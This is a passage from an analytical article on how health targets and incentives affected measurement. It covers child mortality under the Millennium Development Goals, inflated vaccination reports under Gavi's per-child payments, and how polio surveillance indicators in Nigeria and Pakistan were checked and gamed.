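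Malaria gives some idea of how a target could have worked. In 2005 the UN's advisers on the goals recommended handing out treated bed nets on a mass scale, and the United States launched a malaria programme. By McArthur and Rasmussen's figures, the yearly fall in malaria deaths then went from 2.7 to 5.6 per cent. In *Countdown to 2015 country case studies* (2016), Moucheraud, Owen and colleagues found that, in ten countries, coverage grew most for nets, vaccines and other services that basic clinics can deliver. These services had also received strong political and financial support. In four of the countries, a model linked these services to roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the child lives saved in 2012 compared with 2000.

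Child deaths had begun to fall faster before the target existed. The target probably helped in some of the poorest countries by drawing money towards treatments that work, but nobody has shown that it caused the acceleration, let alone the whole fall. Whether the measure stayed accurate is a separate question, because even if economic growth caused the whole fall, the children still survived and their mothers still reported them alive.

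### What the target left out

Goal 4 could have done harm through effort substitution. Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* that global indicators in general can lead a government with limited money to take it from related public goods that the indicators don't cover.

Newborn deaths count towards Goal 4, but they are harder to prevent than later ones. A bed net or a vaccine protects an older child cheaply, while a premature baby may need skilled staff and special equipment. A government judged only on the total therefore has a reason to leave newborns until last. Between 1990 and 2024, mortality at ages 1 to 59 months fell by 65 per cent, while mortality in the first month fell by 53 per cent. In Pakistan after 2000, the rate for older children fell 4.6 times as fast as the rate for newborns.

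The death rate among newborns also fell faster while the target was in force, from a decline of about 1.9 per cent a year in the 1990s to 3.0 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015. Newborns gained less than older children did, and perhaps less than they would have with their own target, which they got only in 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa the number of newborn deaths has stayed near one million a year, because births have increased about as fast as the risk has declined.

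Stunting, meaning that a child is very short for its age, usually because of poor nutrition and repeated illness, was not part of Goal 4. It fell in every country for which Moucheraud and colleagues had figures, by 4.3 per cent a year in Peru, between 1.7 and 2.5 per cent in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Malawi and Tanzania, and 0.6 per cent in Niger. Niger's record is a reason for caution about using child mortality to measure child health. The country met the two-thirds target, yet at its current rate of decline stunting would take over a century to halve. Most of the gain was in survival, but this isn't Goodhart drift, since stunting did not get worse.

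Global figures show that most children saved from dying before age five also survive to 25. About 8 million fewer children under five died in 2024 than in 1990. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) puts all deaths between the ages of 5 and 24 at 2.1 million in 2024. Even if everyone who died in that age group had been saved in early childhood, most of the children saved would still be alive at 25. Death rates don't measure how healthy they are as adults.

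### Newborn deaths recorded as stillbirths

The target excludes stillbirths, in which the baby shows no sign of life at birth. *Understanding Misclassification between Neonatal Deaths and Stillbirths* gives estimates of 2.6 million stillbirths and 2.7 million newborn deaths for 2015. A baby who has a heartbeat or any other sign of life at birth and dies minutes later counts towards the under-five rate, even if it never breathed. Someone could therefore lower the reported rate without saving a child by recording newborn deaths as stillbirths.

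Surveys often confuse stillbirths with newborn deaths. *Stillbirth outcome capture and classification in population-based surveys* reports on interviews with 69,176 women in five countries, which included extra questions about whether the baby had shown any sign of life. Based on those answers, about a quarter of the births first recorded as stillbirths or lost pregnancies were newborn deaths, and fewer errors went the other way. *Comparison of pregnancy and neonatal outcomes* checked a survey in rural Nepal against records that researchers had kept as the births happened, and found that the survey had missed some stillbirths and some newborn deaths. *Provider-mother interactions are associated with birth outcome misclassifications in household surveys* concludes that in Guinea-Bissau, by contrast, confusion between the two may make newborn mortality look too high. Health workers there had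 told many of the mothers very little about what had happened. *Measuring stillbirth and perinatal mortality rates through household surveys* cites earlier work on the Demographic and Health Surveys that found no widespread omission of newborn deaths in most countries, though very early deaths seemed under-reported in about one survey in seven.

These are honest mistakes by grieving or badly informed people, and none of the four studies was designed to catch officials reclassifying deaths on purpose. The pattern of the decline is better evidence on whether officials did this. An error that stays the same size distorts the level of recorded deaths but leaves the trend roughly right, so reclassifying could create a false decline only if it kept growing. That false decline would appear in the first days of life, when a death can be recorded as a stillbirth. The actual decline was steepest between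 one month and five years, when a death cannot plausibly be recorded that way.

### The slowdown since 2015 and the loss of surveys

The Sustainable Development Goals replaced the earlier set in 2015, with a target of at most 25 under-five deaths per 1,000 live births in every country by 2030. Since then the world rate has fallen by only 1.5 per cent a year, 61 per cent slower than between 2000 and 2015. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, of whom 2.3 million were newborns, and expect 60 countries to miss the target. A target alone is not enough to keep progress fast. However, the agencies published both the earlier missed target and this slowdown, which suggests that they are not making the figure look better than it is.

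The recent estimates are less certain than the older ones, though. Only 38 of 200 countries had data for 2024. For the other 162, the UN group extended the curve an average of four and a half years past the last reliable observation, weighting the country's own recent trend and the global trend equally. The uncertainty range for the recent pace is 0.8 to 1.9 per cent, so the slowdown is not in doubt.

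In February 2025 the US government ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, cancelling a five-year contract worth $236.8 million, or about $47 million a year (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). Our World in Data counted 23 surveys under way at the time. In ten of them, interviewers had finished collecting the data but the analysis was incomplete. These included the surveys in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where many of the world's child deaths occur.

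The programme has partly recovered. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years, making it the largest donor. Governments, the World Bank and several UN agencies also contribute. Sixteen surveys were in progress by February 2026. But the staff and annual budget are smaller than before, some countries have postponed their surveys, and ICF has paused the revision of the core questionnaire.

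Fewer surveys will mean longer gaps between observations, though they won't make it easier for a minister to falsify an interview. Between surveys, half of a country's estimated trend comes from trends in the rest of the world. If child mortality rises soon after the latest survey, the published figure can keep falling for years without anyone having cheated.

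## Vaccination coverage reported by governments and found by household surveys

The interviewers who ask mothers about births and deaths also ask which vaccines each child has had. Governments publish their own vaccination figures, compiled from clinic records, so researchers can compare two measurements of coverage. In the early 2000s an international fund paid governments according to the clinic-based figure, while no payment depended on the survey figure.

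Vaccination coverage figures from governments and household surveys usually refer to DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which children should get before their first birthday. Health officials use DTP3 coverage to judge how well a country's routine vaccination works.

### Coverage above 100 per cent

*Administrative coverage* is the number of doses clinics report giving to infants, divided by the official estimate of the number of infants. If the clinics in a district report 900 third doses and the ministry estimates that 1,000 infants live there, coverage is 90 per cent, but either number can be wrong.

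*Towards universal childhood immunisation* (Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), a Statistics Norway study, describes how the dose count went wrong in four African countries. Mozambican health workers ticked a sheet for each vaccination without writing down a name. Some clinics collected all the children's cards and ticked them off before anyone saw a nurse, so a child who needed no vaccine still counted as vaccinated. Other staff filled in the sheet from memory at the end of the month. If a freezer ran out of gas and vaccine spoiled, staff might report the wasted doses as given. Mothers from Mozambique also took their children to Malawi, where vaccination is free, and the six Malawian districts where official coverage most exceeded survey coverage all border Mozambique. The dose count can also be too low, for instance if clinics send no report or the ministry leaves out private doctors.

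Officials usually estimate the number of infants from the last census, which may be ten years old, and often assume that infants make up the same share of the population everywhere. In Mozambique, using new census results raised the coverage rate for the city of Maputo from 66 to 120 per cent.

Brown (2018), in *Definition and use of “valid” district level vaccination coverage*, examined district figures from 96 countries for 2016 and found that 76 of them had at least one district reporting coverage above 100 per cent. In Bangladesh, 97 per cent of districts did. Countries summarized these figures for WHO and UNICEF on a form whose top category was "95 per cent or more", so an impossible 130 per cent counted towards the global target of at least 80 per cent in every district. Brown had district figures for 22 of the countries credited with meeting both that target and the matching national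 one, and ten of the 22 had at least one district above 100 per cent. Errors that leave a figure below 100 per cent, such as reporting 85 per cent when the true coverage is 60, are harder to notice.

### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi is a partnership of governments, UN agencies and private donors, set up in 2000 to vaccinate children in the poorest countries. It spends most of its money on vaccines, but one early programme gave governments cash. For a country's first two years, the amount depended on how many additional children it planned to vaccinate. From the third year, Gavi paid $20 for each additional child the government *reported* as having had all three doses.

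Gavi sent auditors to randomly chosen clinics to look for the reported doses in the clinics' own records, and a country qualified for the reward if they could trace at least 80 per cent, according to Bosch-Capblanch in *The accuracy of the immunisation information systems*. In 20 of the 47 countries audited between 2001 and 2005, at least a fifth of the reported doses had no record behind them, according to Pond, Bekele and colleagues (2021) in *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*. But the auditors only compared the reports with the clinics' records, so they would not have caught a nurse who wrote false entries in the clinic register.

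Lim, Stein and colleagues compared governments' vaccination reports with household surveys in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (2008). In 51 countries that received Gavi payments, governments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children by 2006. The estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimate, but it had paid $290 million.

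Of the 51 governments, 39 overstated the increase and eight understated it. In the other four countries, which CTV News listed as Armenia, Somalia, Zimbabwe and Myanmar, the surveys found no additional vaccinated children. In the year countries joined the programme, official and survey figures agreed fairly well on average. The gap then widened and was statistically clear by the sixth and seventh years.

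Roll-Hansen and colleagues, who reviewed this work for Norway's aid agency, thought the gap was real but had doubts about the $140 million. That sum includes the first two years, when a false report earned a government nothing extra. Gavi put the overpayment at $30–40 million, using WHO and UNICEF's estimates of coverage. Results for single countries are also uncertain. Sudan appears among the over-reporters with about 266,000 additional children, but its survey-based range runs from a fall of 204,000 to a rise of 454,000. For years without a survey, a statistical model estimated coverage, and it could miss a sudden real improvement after the last survey.

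Even on Lim and colleagues' figures, about half of the reported gain was real. Official coverage worldwide rose from 81 to 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006, while survey coverage rose from 69 to 74 per cent. The gap between official and survey coverage grew, but more children were vaccinated, so the 51 countries as a group did not show Goodhart drift. The four countries where no additional children were vaccinated fit the definition better.

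### Who was misleading whom

Health ministries may not have lied for money. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) points out that the eight governments that reported too few children don't fit the picture of a "clever, greedy bureaucrat". In the University of Washington's announcement of his study, Stephen Lim said that nobody knew exactly why the gap was so large, and that the cause might be poor record-keeping or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. But he thought it was clear that the gaps began to widen when Gavi's money arrived.

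Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, distinguish two kinds of deception, the first of which is a government misleading a foreign donor. To study this kind, they compare how African governments reported coverage for DTP3, which Gavi paid them to increase, and for the measles vaccine, which earned no such payment. They conclude that Gavi's payments led 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by about 5 per cent.

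Frontline staff can also mislead their own government, as school enrolment figures show. Several African countries abolished primary school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, which gave head teachers a reason to exaggerate enrolment. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary for the Center for Global Development, reports that official enrolment exceeded survey enrolment by 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished fees, and that the gap then grew by about 10 points. Kenya's official enrolment rate jumped in 2003, the year its fees ended, but household surveys did not show the same jump. A ministry may believe the inflated figures and use them to decide how many schools to build and teachers to hire.

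Frontline staff have reasons to exaggerate vaccination too, even if none of the $20 reaches them. Pond and colleagues interviewed 106 Ethiopian health officials, and interviewees in every region mentioned false reporting by staff who wanted recognition or promotion. *Assessment of immunization data quality of routine reports in Ho municipality* describes clinics in Ghana that tended to over-report so that senior staff would stop reprimanding them.

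*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* matched 71 surveys with official figures. For DTP3 and four other vaccines, the official figure was higher than the survey figure by a median of 26 to 30 points, whether or not the country was eligible for Gavi's money. This suggests that Gavi's reward was not the main cause of the inflation, because DTP3 would then have been more inflated than the other vaccines.

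This test has weaknesses. If a ministry underestimates the number of infants, coverage of every vaccine looks too high. Clinics usually give DTP and polio vaccine at the same visit, so a false entry for the visit can inflate both. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston 2014) mentions that the $20 scheme had ended by 2014, so some of the surveys may cover children born after the payments stopped. Still, 26 to 30 points is several times the 5 per cent that Sandefur and Glassman attribute to the reward. The samples of countries differ, but most of the inflation seems to have had other causes, with the money adding a little more.

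A small overstatement of coverage could still cost Gavi a lot, because Gavi paid for increases in coverage. If coverage rises from 60 to 65 per cent and a ministry reports 68, it has overstated coverage by about 5 per cent but the increase by 60 per cent. This is probably why Sandefur and Glassman's estimate looks so much milder than Lim and colleagues', though both concern the same scheme.

### Whether Gavi raised real coverage

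Two teams have estimated how much of the real gain was due to Gavi, and they disagree. Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, used *difference in differences*. They took the change in coverage in 51 countries eligible for Gavi's support and subtracted the change in 37 lower-middle-income countries that were never eligible, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. They estimated that Gavi raised DTP3 coverage by 12 percentage points and measles coverage by nearly 9 over the period to 2016. The two groups had followed parallel trends before Gavi existed, which supports the comparison.

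The coverage figures in this study came from WHO and UNICEF, which rely partly on the government reports that Gavi had been paying for, so some of the reported gain may not be real. When the researchers also allowed for differences in schooling, urban population and political rights, the estimated gain in DTP3 coverage fell to 6.8 points. They also found that Gavi's support led to about 12 fewer deaths under the age of five per 1,000 live births, a result that doesn't depend on vaccination reports. But Gavi paid for other vaccines too, so the fall in deaths can't confirm the gain in DTP3 coverage.

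*The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) used a *regression discontinuity* to estimate Gavi's effect on coverage. Gavi at first accepted only countries with a national income of up to $1,000 per person. Countries just below that line should be much like those just above it, apart from Gavi's help, so Gavi probably caused any jump in coverage at the line. For DTP3, the jump was almost exactly zero. The vaccine cost about ten cents a child in 2001, and countries near the line were already buying it, so Gavi's free doses largely replaced purchases that governments would have made anyway.

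Dykstra and colleagues stress that their result applies only near the eligibility line and can't rule out gains in the poorest countries. That limit may not fully explain why the two studies differ, because Jaupart and colleagues also found a gain of 13.9 points when they compared only the richer half of the eligible countries with the poorer half of the others. This comparison had only 31 countries and a wide margin of error, and it covered a much broader range of countries than those right beside the line. Gavi probably helped most where governments could not afford vaccines, but how much it helped the better-off recipients is unsettled.

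Neither study isolates the effect of the $20 payment, and nobody has shown how many children were vaccinated because governments wanted the money. About three quarters of Gavi's spending up to 2013 went on vaccines, which could have raised coverage without any reward for reporting it.

### When the surveys are wrong

All these comparisons treat household surveys as the better measurement, and in Ethiopia it is hard to be sure. Three times, a Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) gave a shockingly low figure, and within about a year of each one Ethiopia also held a survey devoted to vaccination (EPI, for Expanded Programme on Immunization). Pond and colleagues set the results side by side:

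| Year measured | Survey | Children with a written record | DTP3 coverage in the survey | Official coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | DHS | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| 2000 | EPI | 52% | 56% | 42% |
| 2004 | DHS | 37% | 32% | 66% |
| 2005 | EPI | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 2010 | DHS | 29% | 36% | 86% |
| 2011 | EPI | 63% | 60% | 87% |
| 2015 | DHS | 57% | 53% | 96% |

Real coverage can't have moved up and down like this, and the usual sampling error of about 2 points is far too small to explain it. In each pair, the survey that found more written records also found higher coverage. Where there is no record, interviewers rely on the mother's memory. For 595 children in the last EPI survey, the researchers had both the mother's answers and the nearest clinic's register. Coverage was 47 per cent according to the mothers and 78 per cent according to the registers. Pond and colleagues take this as evidence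 that mothers forget doses. That is probably right, although falsified registers would produce the same gap.

Errors of memory don't always go in that direction. Lim and colleagues cited 16 comparisons of mothers' answers with records. The answers overstated coverage in seven, understated it in five and showed no clear difference in four. Surveys also conflict in countries other than Ethiopia. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys in Pakistan that put DTP3 coverage for 2012 at 65 and 81 per cent.

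During the COVID-19 pandemic, the gap between surveys and official figures reversed. Markhof reports in *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?* that phone surveys in 36 low- and middle-income countries gave vaccination rates 47 per cent higher on average than official records. Markhof and colleagues ran six experiments in sub-Saharan Africa, each changing one feature of a survey. The phone surveys had usually interviewed whoever knew most about the household, often its head, so they included too many men and older people. When the researchers picked a household member at random, or asked the usual person about everyone at home, the gap shrank by 42 per cent on average. Telling people which answer the interviewer expected made no difference.

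A gap of 9 points remained, when most of these countries had officially vaccinated barely 15 per cent of their people. The researchers suspect slow official reporting, since about two thirds of the governments in the region had gone two months or more without an update. So surveys can overstate coverage and official records can understate it. In Ethiopia in 2010 and 2011, however, even the higher of the two survey estimates was 27 points below the official figure, and mothers forgetting their children's vaccinations is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

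### How WHO and UNICEF reconcile the figures

Each year a joint WHO and UNICEF panel makes one estimate for each country and vaccine. Burton, Monasch and colleagues (2009) explain the rules in *WHO and UNICEF estimates of national infant immunization coverage*. If surveys come within about 10 percentage points of the official figure, the panel accepts the official figure. If surveys differ from it by a fairly constant amount, the panel keeps the official trend but shifts it to the level of the surveys. If the difference is not consistent and the surveys look more reliable, the panel uses the surveys and draws straight lines between their results. The panel never sets an estimate above 99 per cent.

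The panel also corrects for errors in mothers' memory. Suppose that 90 per cent of children with vaccination cards had the first dose and 81 per cent had the third, so a tenth of those who started dropped out. If mothers without cards report a first dose for 70 per cent of their children, the panel assumes that a tenth of these children also dropped out and estimates third-dose coverage at 63 per cent, regardless of how many third doses the mothers reported.

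These rules rely on judgement, and the panel sends its drafts to governments for comment. A government that overstates coverage by 9 points may keep its figure. After the second pair of surveys in Ethiopia, the panel decided that the official figures were reliable and raised its estimates in line with them for six years, until the next survey. Over those years Gavi paid Ethiopia $13.96 million in rewards for increases in reported vaccinations. The next two surveys found coverage of 36 and 60 per cent, while the official figures were 86 and 87.

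Gavi replied to Lim and colleagues that it had chosen government figures because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own record-keeping instead of building a parallel system. It suspended the payments while a task team investigated, and said that nobody had found any misuse of the money. In March 2009 the team recommended that Gavi base rewards on the WHO and UNICEF estimates instead of government reports. Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries, and later closed the scheme.

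Official figures did not become more accurate after the scheme ended. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* measured how far the panel adjusted them. In 1999 the average correction was less than 1 point. By 2017 the panel was cutting low-income countries' figures by 6 points on average. It lowered more than a quarter of them by at least 10 points and raised 1 per cent by that much. The panel may have become stricter. But if the figures did get worse, something other than the $20 payment was responsible, and pressure on clinic staff from their superiors is a likely cause.

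UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) estimates that 85 per cent of the world's infants received DTP3 in 2025 and that about 13.5 million received no vaccine at all. Countries submitted only 18 national surveys for this round, compared with 50 the year before and an average of 33 a year between 2015 and 2019, as funding for household surveys has shrunk. Without a new survey, the panel has little to check the government's figure against, as in Ethiopia during the six years when the panel followed the official trend.

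## Polio surveillance that is itself measured

A health ministry can inflate its vaccination figures by reporting more doses than its clinics gave, but it can lower its polio count more easily, by not looking for cases. A district where nobody examines paralysed children will report zero polio every year, just as a district without polio would. According to *Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Global Poliovirus Surveillance*, countries reported 33 per cent fewer cases of the kind of paralysis that polio causes in the first nine months of 2020, during the pandemic, than in the same months of 2019. Some of that fall may have been real, since people were mixing less and catching fewer infections, but much of it was probably due to weaker surveillance.

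The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, UNICEF and others that began in 1988, measures how well countries search for polio as well as how much of it they find. It expects every country to keep finding a minimum number of paralysed children who do *not* have polio.

### From a paralysed child to a gene sequence

Poliovirus spreads mainly through faeces and comes in three types. Most infected people never know they have it, so one paralysed child implies hundreds of infections. Among people without immunity, the wild virus causes paralysis in about one in 200 infections with type 1, one in 2,000 with type 2 and one in 1,000 with type 3, according to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*.

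The paralysis comes on suddenly and leaves the limb limp, which doctors call *acute flaccid paralysis*. Other illnesses produce the same symptoms, as does an injection that damages a nerve, so the system tests every case in children under 15:

1. Someone reports the child. In Pakistan, surveillance staff visit hospitals, search the patient registers and sign the ones they have checked, and any health worker or community informant can also report a case, as *Understanding barriers to stool adequacy* describes.
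2. An officer examines the child, records when the paralysis began, and collects two stool samples at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of that date.
3. The samples travel, kept cold, to one of 144 accredited laboratories, which test them for poliovirus.
4. If a laboratory finds the virus, specialists sequence part of its genes and compare it with earlier viruses.

### Two indicators of whether anyone is looking

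*Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standards for polio surveillance. A country should find at least two cases of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15, and at least 80 per cent of all paralysis cases should have *adequate stools*, meaning two samples collected on time and delivered in good condition.

At the minimum rate, a district with 200,000 children under 15 should find four cases of non-polio paralysis a year. Suppose it finds one, and that over several years only 60 per cent of its cases have had adequate stool samples. If officers miss children with polio as often as they miss the others, they hear about at most one in four, and the chance that a child with polio gets a proper test is at most 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. At that rate, nearly seven children on average would be paralysed before one was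 properly tested, which for type 1 means about 1,300 infections. By the same reasoning, a district that found all four cases and had adequate samples from 80 per cent would reach its first proper test after about 250 infections, though both districts might have reported zero polio the year before.

In 2024, for example, Papua New Guinea found 1.1 cases of acute flaccid paralysis per 100,000 children, and about 54 per cent of those cases had adequate stool samples. It reported no poliovirus that year, which is weak evidence that it had none.

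Passing the test is weaker evidence about the quality of surveillance than failing it. *Population sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis and environmental surveillance* points out that the true rate of non-polio paralysis in a population is unknown and varies with the local diseases. Pakistan reported 25 cases per 100,000 children in 2024. If the true rate in some district is close to that, its officers could meet the minimum of two while missing most cases.

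The first indicator, the non-polio rate, also gives local officers a reason to report paralysed children. If they were judged only on the number of polio cases, they would gain by overlooking these children. But officers judged on the non-polio rate can also gain by reporting children who are not paralysed.

### Borno in 2016

Nigeria's last known case of wild polio had begun in July 2014. A year later, *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2015) reported that the country was finding 13 cases of non-polio paralysis per 100,000 children and had collected adequate stool samples from 99 per cent of cases. The rate in Borno, a north-eastern state where insurgents held much of the countryside, was 17.0 per 100,000. WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in 2015. For 23 months, all the paralysis cases and sewage samples tested were negative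 for wild type 1 virus, according to *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*.

Then, in July and August 2016, the virus paralysed four small children in Borno. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that its closest known relative had last appeared in the state in 2013, so it had been spreading unseen for about three years. (The gap may have been longer. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* dates the link to 2012, and *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict* dates it to 2011.)

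For two years polio workers had been unable to work properly in about half of Borno's settlements. The state still scored more than eight times the minimum because its rate was a statewide average. If officers find 34 cases per 100,000 children in one half of a state and cannot enter the other half, the state scores 17. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* reports that the programme knew about this gap in surveillance, but many of its staff believed that the people there were too few and too scattered to keep the virus going. Reviewers also found inconsistent reporting in parts of Borno that staff could reach freely, so insecurity explained only part of the problem.

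### Reported cases that were not paralysis

Outside experts had called Nigeria's polio surveillance indicators unrealistically high. Between 2017 and 2019, the programme sent reviewers from other parts of the country to recheck 1,600 recent cases in 16 high-scoring states by questioning the children's families at home. WHO's local staff had already verified every case as acute flaccid paralysis (sudden limpness in the limbs) with timely stool samples. *Experience and findings from surveillance peer review in Nigeria, August 2017-May 2019* (Hamisu, Etapelong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reviewers confirmed this kind of paralysis in 77 per cent of cases and timely samples in 79 per cent. Many of the children without it had malaria, sickle cell disease, malnutrition or stiff rather than limp limbs.

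The 16 states had reported an average of 26 cases per 100,000 children. Removing the false ones leaves about 20, still ten times the minimum. The states had also reported timely stool samples for 98 per cent of cases, but if only 79 per cent of those were really timely, the true figure was about 77 per cent, just below the standard.

To explain the wrong dates, Hamisu and colleagues suggest that officers may have questioned families badly, altered dates on purpose, or left out children they had found too late. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, and some families were recalling events from up to three months earlier, so the wrong dates suggest fabrication but don't prove it. A perfect score could also mislead. In Ekiti state the reviewers confirmed every case as true paralysis, but all of them were nerve injuries from injections, which raised the concern that officers there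 were missing other kinds of paralysis.

After the early reviews, the programme retrained its officers and reconsidered how much weight to give the indicators when judging their work. *Profile of polio-compatible cases in Nigeria, 2006–2016* gives the national rate for 2016 as 19.5. By 2018 it had fallen to 9.1, and Hamisu and colleagues attribute the beginning of the decline to better data. The indicator fell at least partly because reporting had become more honest. By 2024 it had risen to 14.9, which could mean more thorough searching or a return to less honest reporting.

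### Sequencing and sewage

Poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady pace, so the number of differences between two viruses shows roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. Where surveillance is good, each new virus closely resembles one that a laboratory has recently identified. Specialists call a virus an *orphan* if it differs from its nearest known relative by 1.5 per cent or more in one standard stretch of genes. Such a virus must have passed through a long chain of people whom nobody tested.

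Etsano and colleagues report how many of Nigeria's sequenced wild viruses were this different in the years before the Borno cases: 10 of 103 in 2012, 10 of 53 in 2013 and two of six in 2014. The 2014 counts are tiny, but the sequences were a warning sign that did not show up in the two surveillance indicators, which all 11 high-risk states passed that year.

Sequencing is a much better independent check than a second look at the same paperwork, because an officer can write a false date on a form but can't change how closely one virus is related to another. It only works when there is a virus to sequence, and for 23 months Nigeria's laboratories had no wild virus.

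Sewage testing can find poliovirus before it paralyses anyone, because infected people excrete it for weeks, usually without symptoms. In late 2024, five European countries found vaccine-derived poliovirus in their sewage, although it had not paralysed any children there. Sewage testing can also show whether a change in the case count is real. Wild cases in Pakistan rose from 6 in 2023 to 74 in 2024, and the share of sewage samples containing the wild virus rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The rise in cases therefore didn't happen just because officers found more of the sick children.

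Sewage testing has its own version of the non-polio rate. Related gut viruses called enteroviruses are so common that a good sample from a crowded place should usually contain one. To meet the standard, more than 80 per cent of a country's collection sites must find an enterovirus in more than half of their samples. Whitmire and colleagues report that only 10 of 28 high-risk countries met it in 2024, compared with 12 of 27 the year before. Sites also cover only the people whose waste reaches them. Borno had four sites in 2015, and none detected the wild virus that was spreading elsewhere in the state.

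### Ink on the little finger

In vaccination campaigns, workers go door to door, give each child under five two drops of vaccine, and mark the child's little finger with ink. Sughra Ayaz, who had done this work in south-eastern Pakistan for a decade, said some managers had told workers to mark children who had received no vaccine, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in ABC News' *Polio nearly beaten* (2025). "There is so much pressure," she said in Arab News' version, *The world nearly beat polio*. WHO's polio director acknowledged "operational challenges" in Pakistan and Afghanistan but said the programme had robust monitoring, according to PBS's *The world nearly beat polio*.

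One part of that monitoring is *lot quality assurance sampling*, a method that factories use to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few items. Surveyors check a small random sample of children after a campaign, then pass or fail the district. Suppose they check 60 children and pass the district if no more than three lack the mark. A district where 80 per cent of children have the mark would pass about once in a thousand surveys, and one where 95 per cent have it would pass about two times in three. A sample this small can't measure coverage precisely, but it will almost always detect a very poor campaign. In Nigeria's high-risk states, the share of local areas that reached the 90 per cent standard rose from 47 to 75 per cent between January 2014 and July 2015.

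These surveys detect teams that skipped a street and claimed to have visited it. They are much weaker against the fraud that Ayaz described, because a surveyor who looks for ink will count a falsely marked child as vaccinated. Asking parents helps only if they are willing to tell the truth, and those who refused the vaccine but accepted the ink may not be. Bad campaigns eventually show up in the number of polio cases. Pakistan gave 290 million doses of oral vaccine in its 2024 campaigns, 25 per cent more than in 2023, and wild cases still rose twelvefold. False marking doesn't fully explain the rise, since attacks on health workers, families' weariness with repeated campaigns and movement across the Afghan border also left children unvaccinated. The low count before the rise may have been partly luck. Dawn reported that the programme's Independent Monitoring Board thought Pakistan's apparent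 progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of COVID-19 precautions.

### What a count of wild virus leaves out

The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. The virus soon dies out if most children are immune, but if many are not, it can spread for long enough to mutate back into a form that paralyses, called *vaccine-derived* poliovirus. A child paralysed by it is no better off than one paralysed by wild polio, but is not included in the count of wild polio cases.

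Type 2 was the most common source of these outbreaks, and experts declared the wild form of type 2 eradicated in 2015. In 2016 countries therefore switched to an oral vaccine without type 2 and added at least one injection of killed virus, which can't mutate back. Children born later had less protection against any type 2 vaccine virus still circulating, and in poorly vaccinated areas it spread. Health workers then had to fight the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, first the old kind and later a new one that is less likely to mutate back.

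| Paralysed children | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild virus | 12 | 99 |
| Vaccine-derived virus, all types | 529 | 464 |
| Vaccine-derived virus, type 2 only | 395 | 449 |

The wild polio count left out 98 per cent of the children with laboratory-confirmed polio in these outbreaks in 2023, and on that count alone the year looked like a great success. The initiative publishes both the wild and the vaccine-derived counts, and its strategy for 2022–2026 had a second goal of stopping vaccine-derived outbreaks. It missed both goals, which were due by the end of 2023 (Independent Monitoring Board, 2025), and has since moved its target for ending all transmission to 2029.

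### Counts and surveillance in 2025 and 2026

GPEI (2025) had counted 91 vaccine-derived cases by 22 July 2025, compared with 117 at the same point in 2024. These early counts are far from complete, since the 2024 total eventually reached 464.

On 24 February 2026, GPEI (2026) listed no wild polio cases worldwide for the year so far. That zero was hard to interpret because Afghanistan sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and the closure of the border with Pakistan had disrupted shipments since 12 October 2025. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) describes a substantial backlog of untested samples and warns that the results could change the current assessment.

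Afghanistan had recorded 42 wild polio cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had reported only 11 cases by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

The search for cases improved in 2024, when 25 of 28 high-risk countries met both paralysis indicators nationally, up from 21 in 2023, but there are signs that it has weakened since. WHO's *Polio Transition Progress* (2026) reports that among countries moving polio work into their ordinary health services, the number meeting the minimum rate of non-polio paralysis fell from 18 to 13 between December 2024 and June 2025. Part of that fall may come from comparing a full year with half of one. Sewage testing also became less sensitive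 over the same period, although laboratory results arrived faster.

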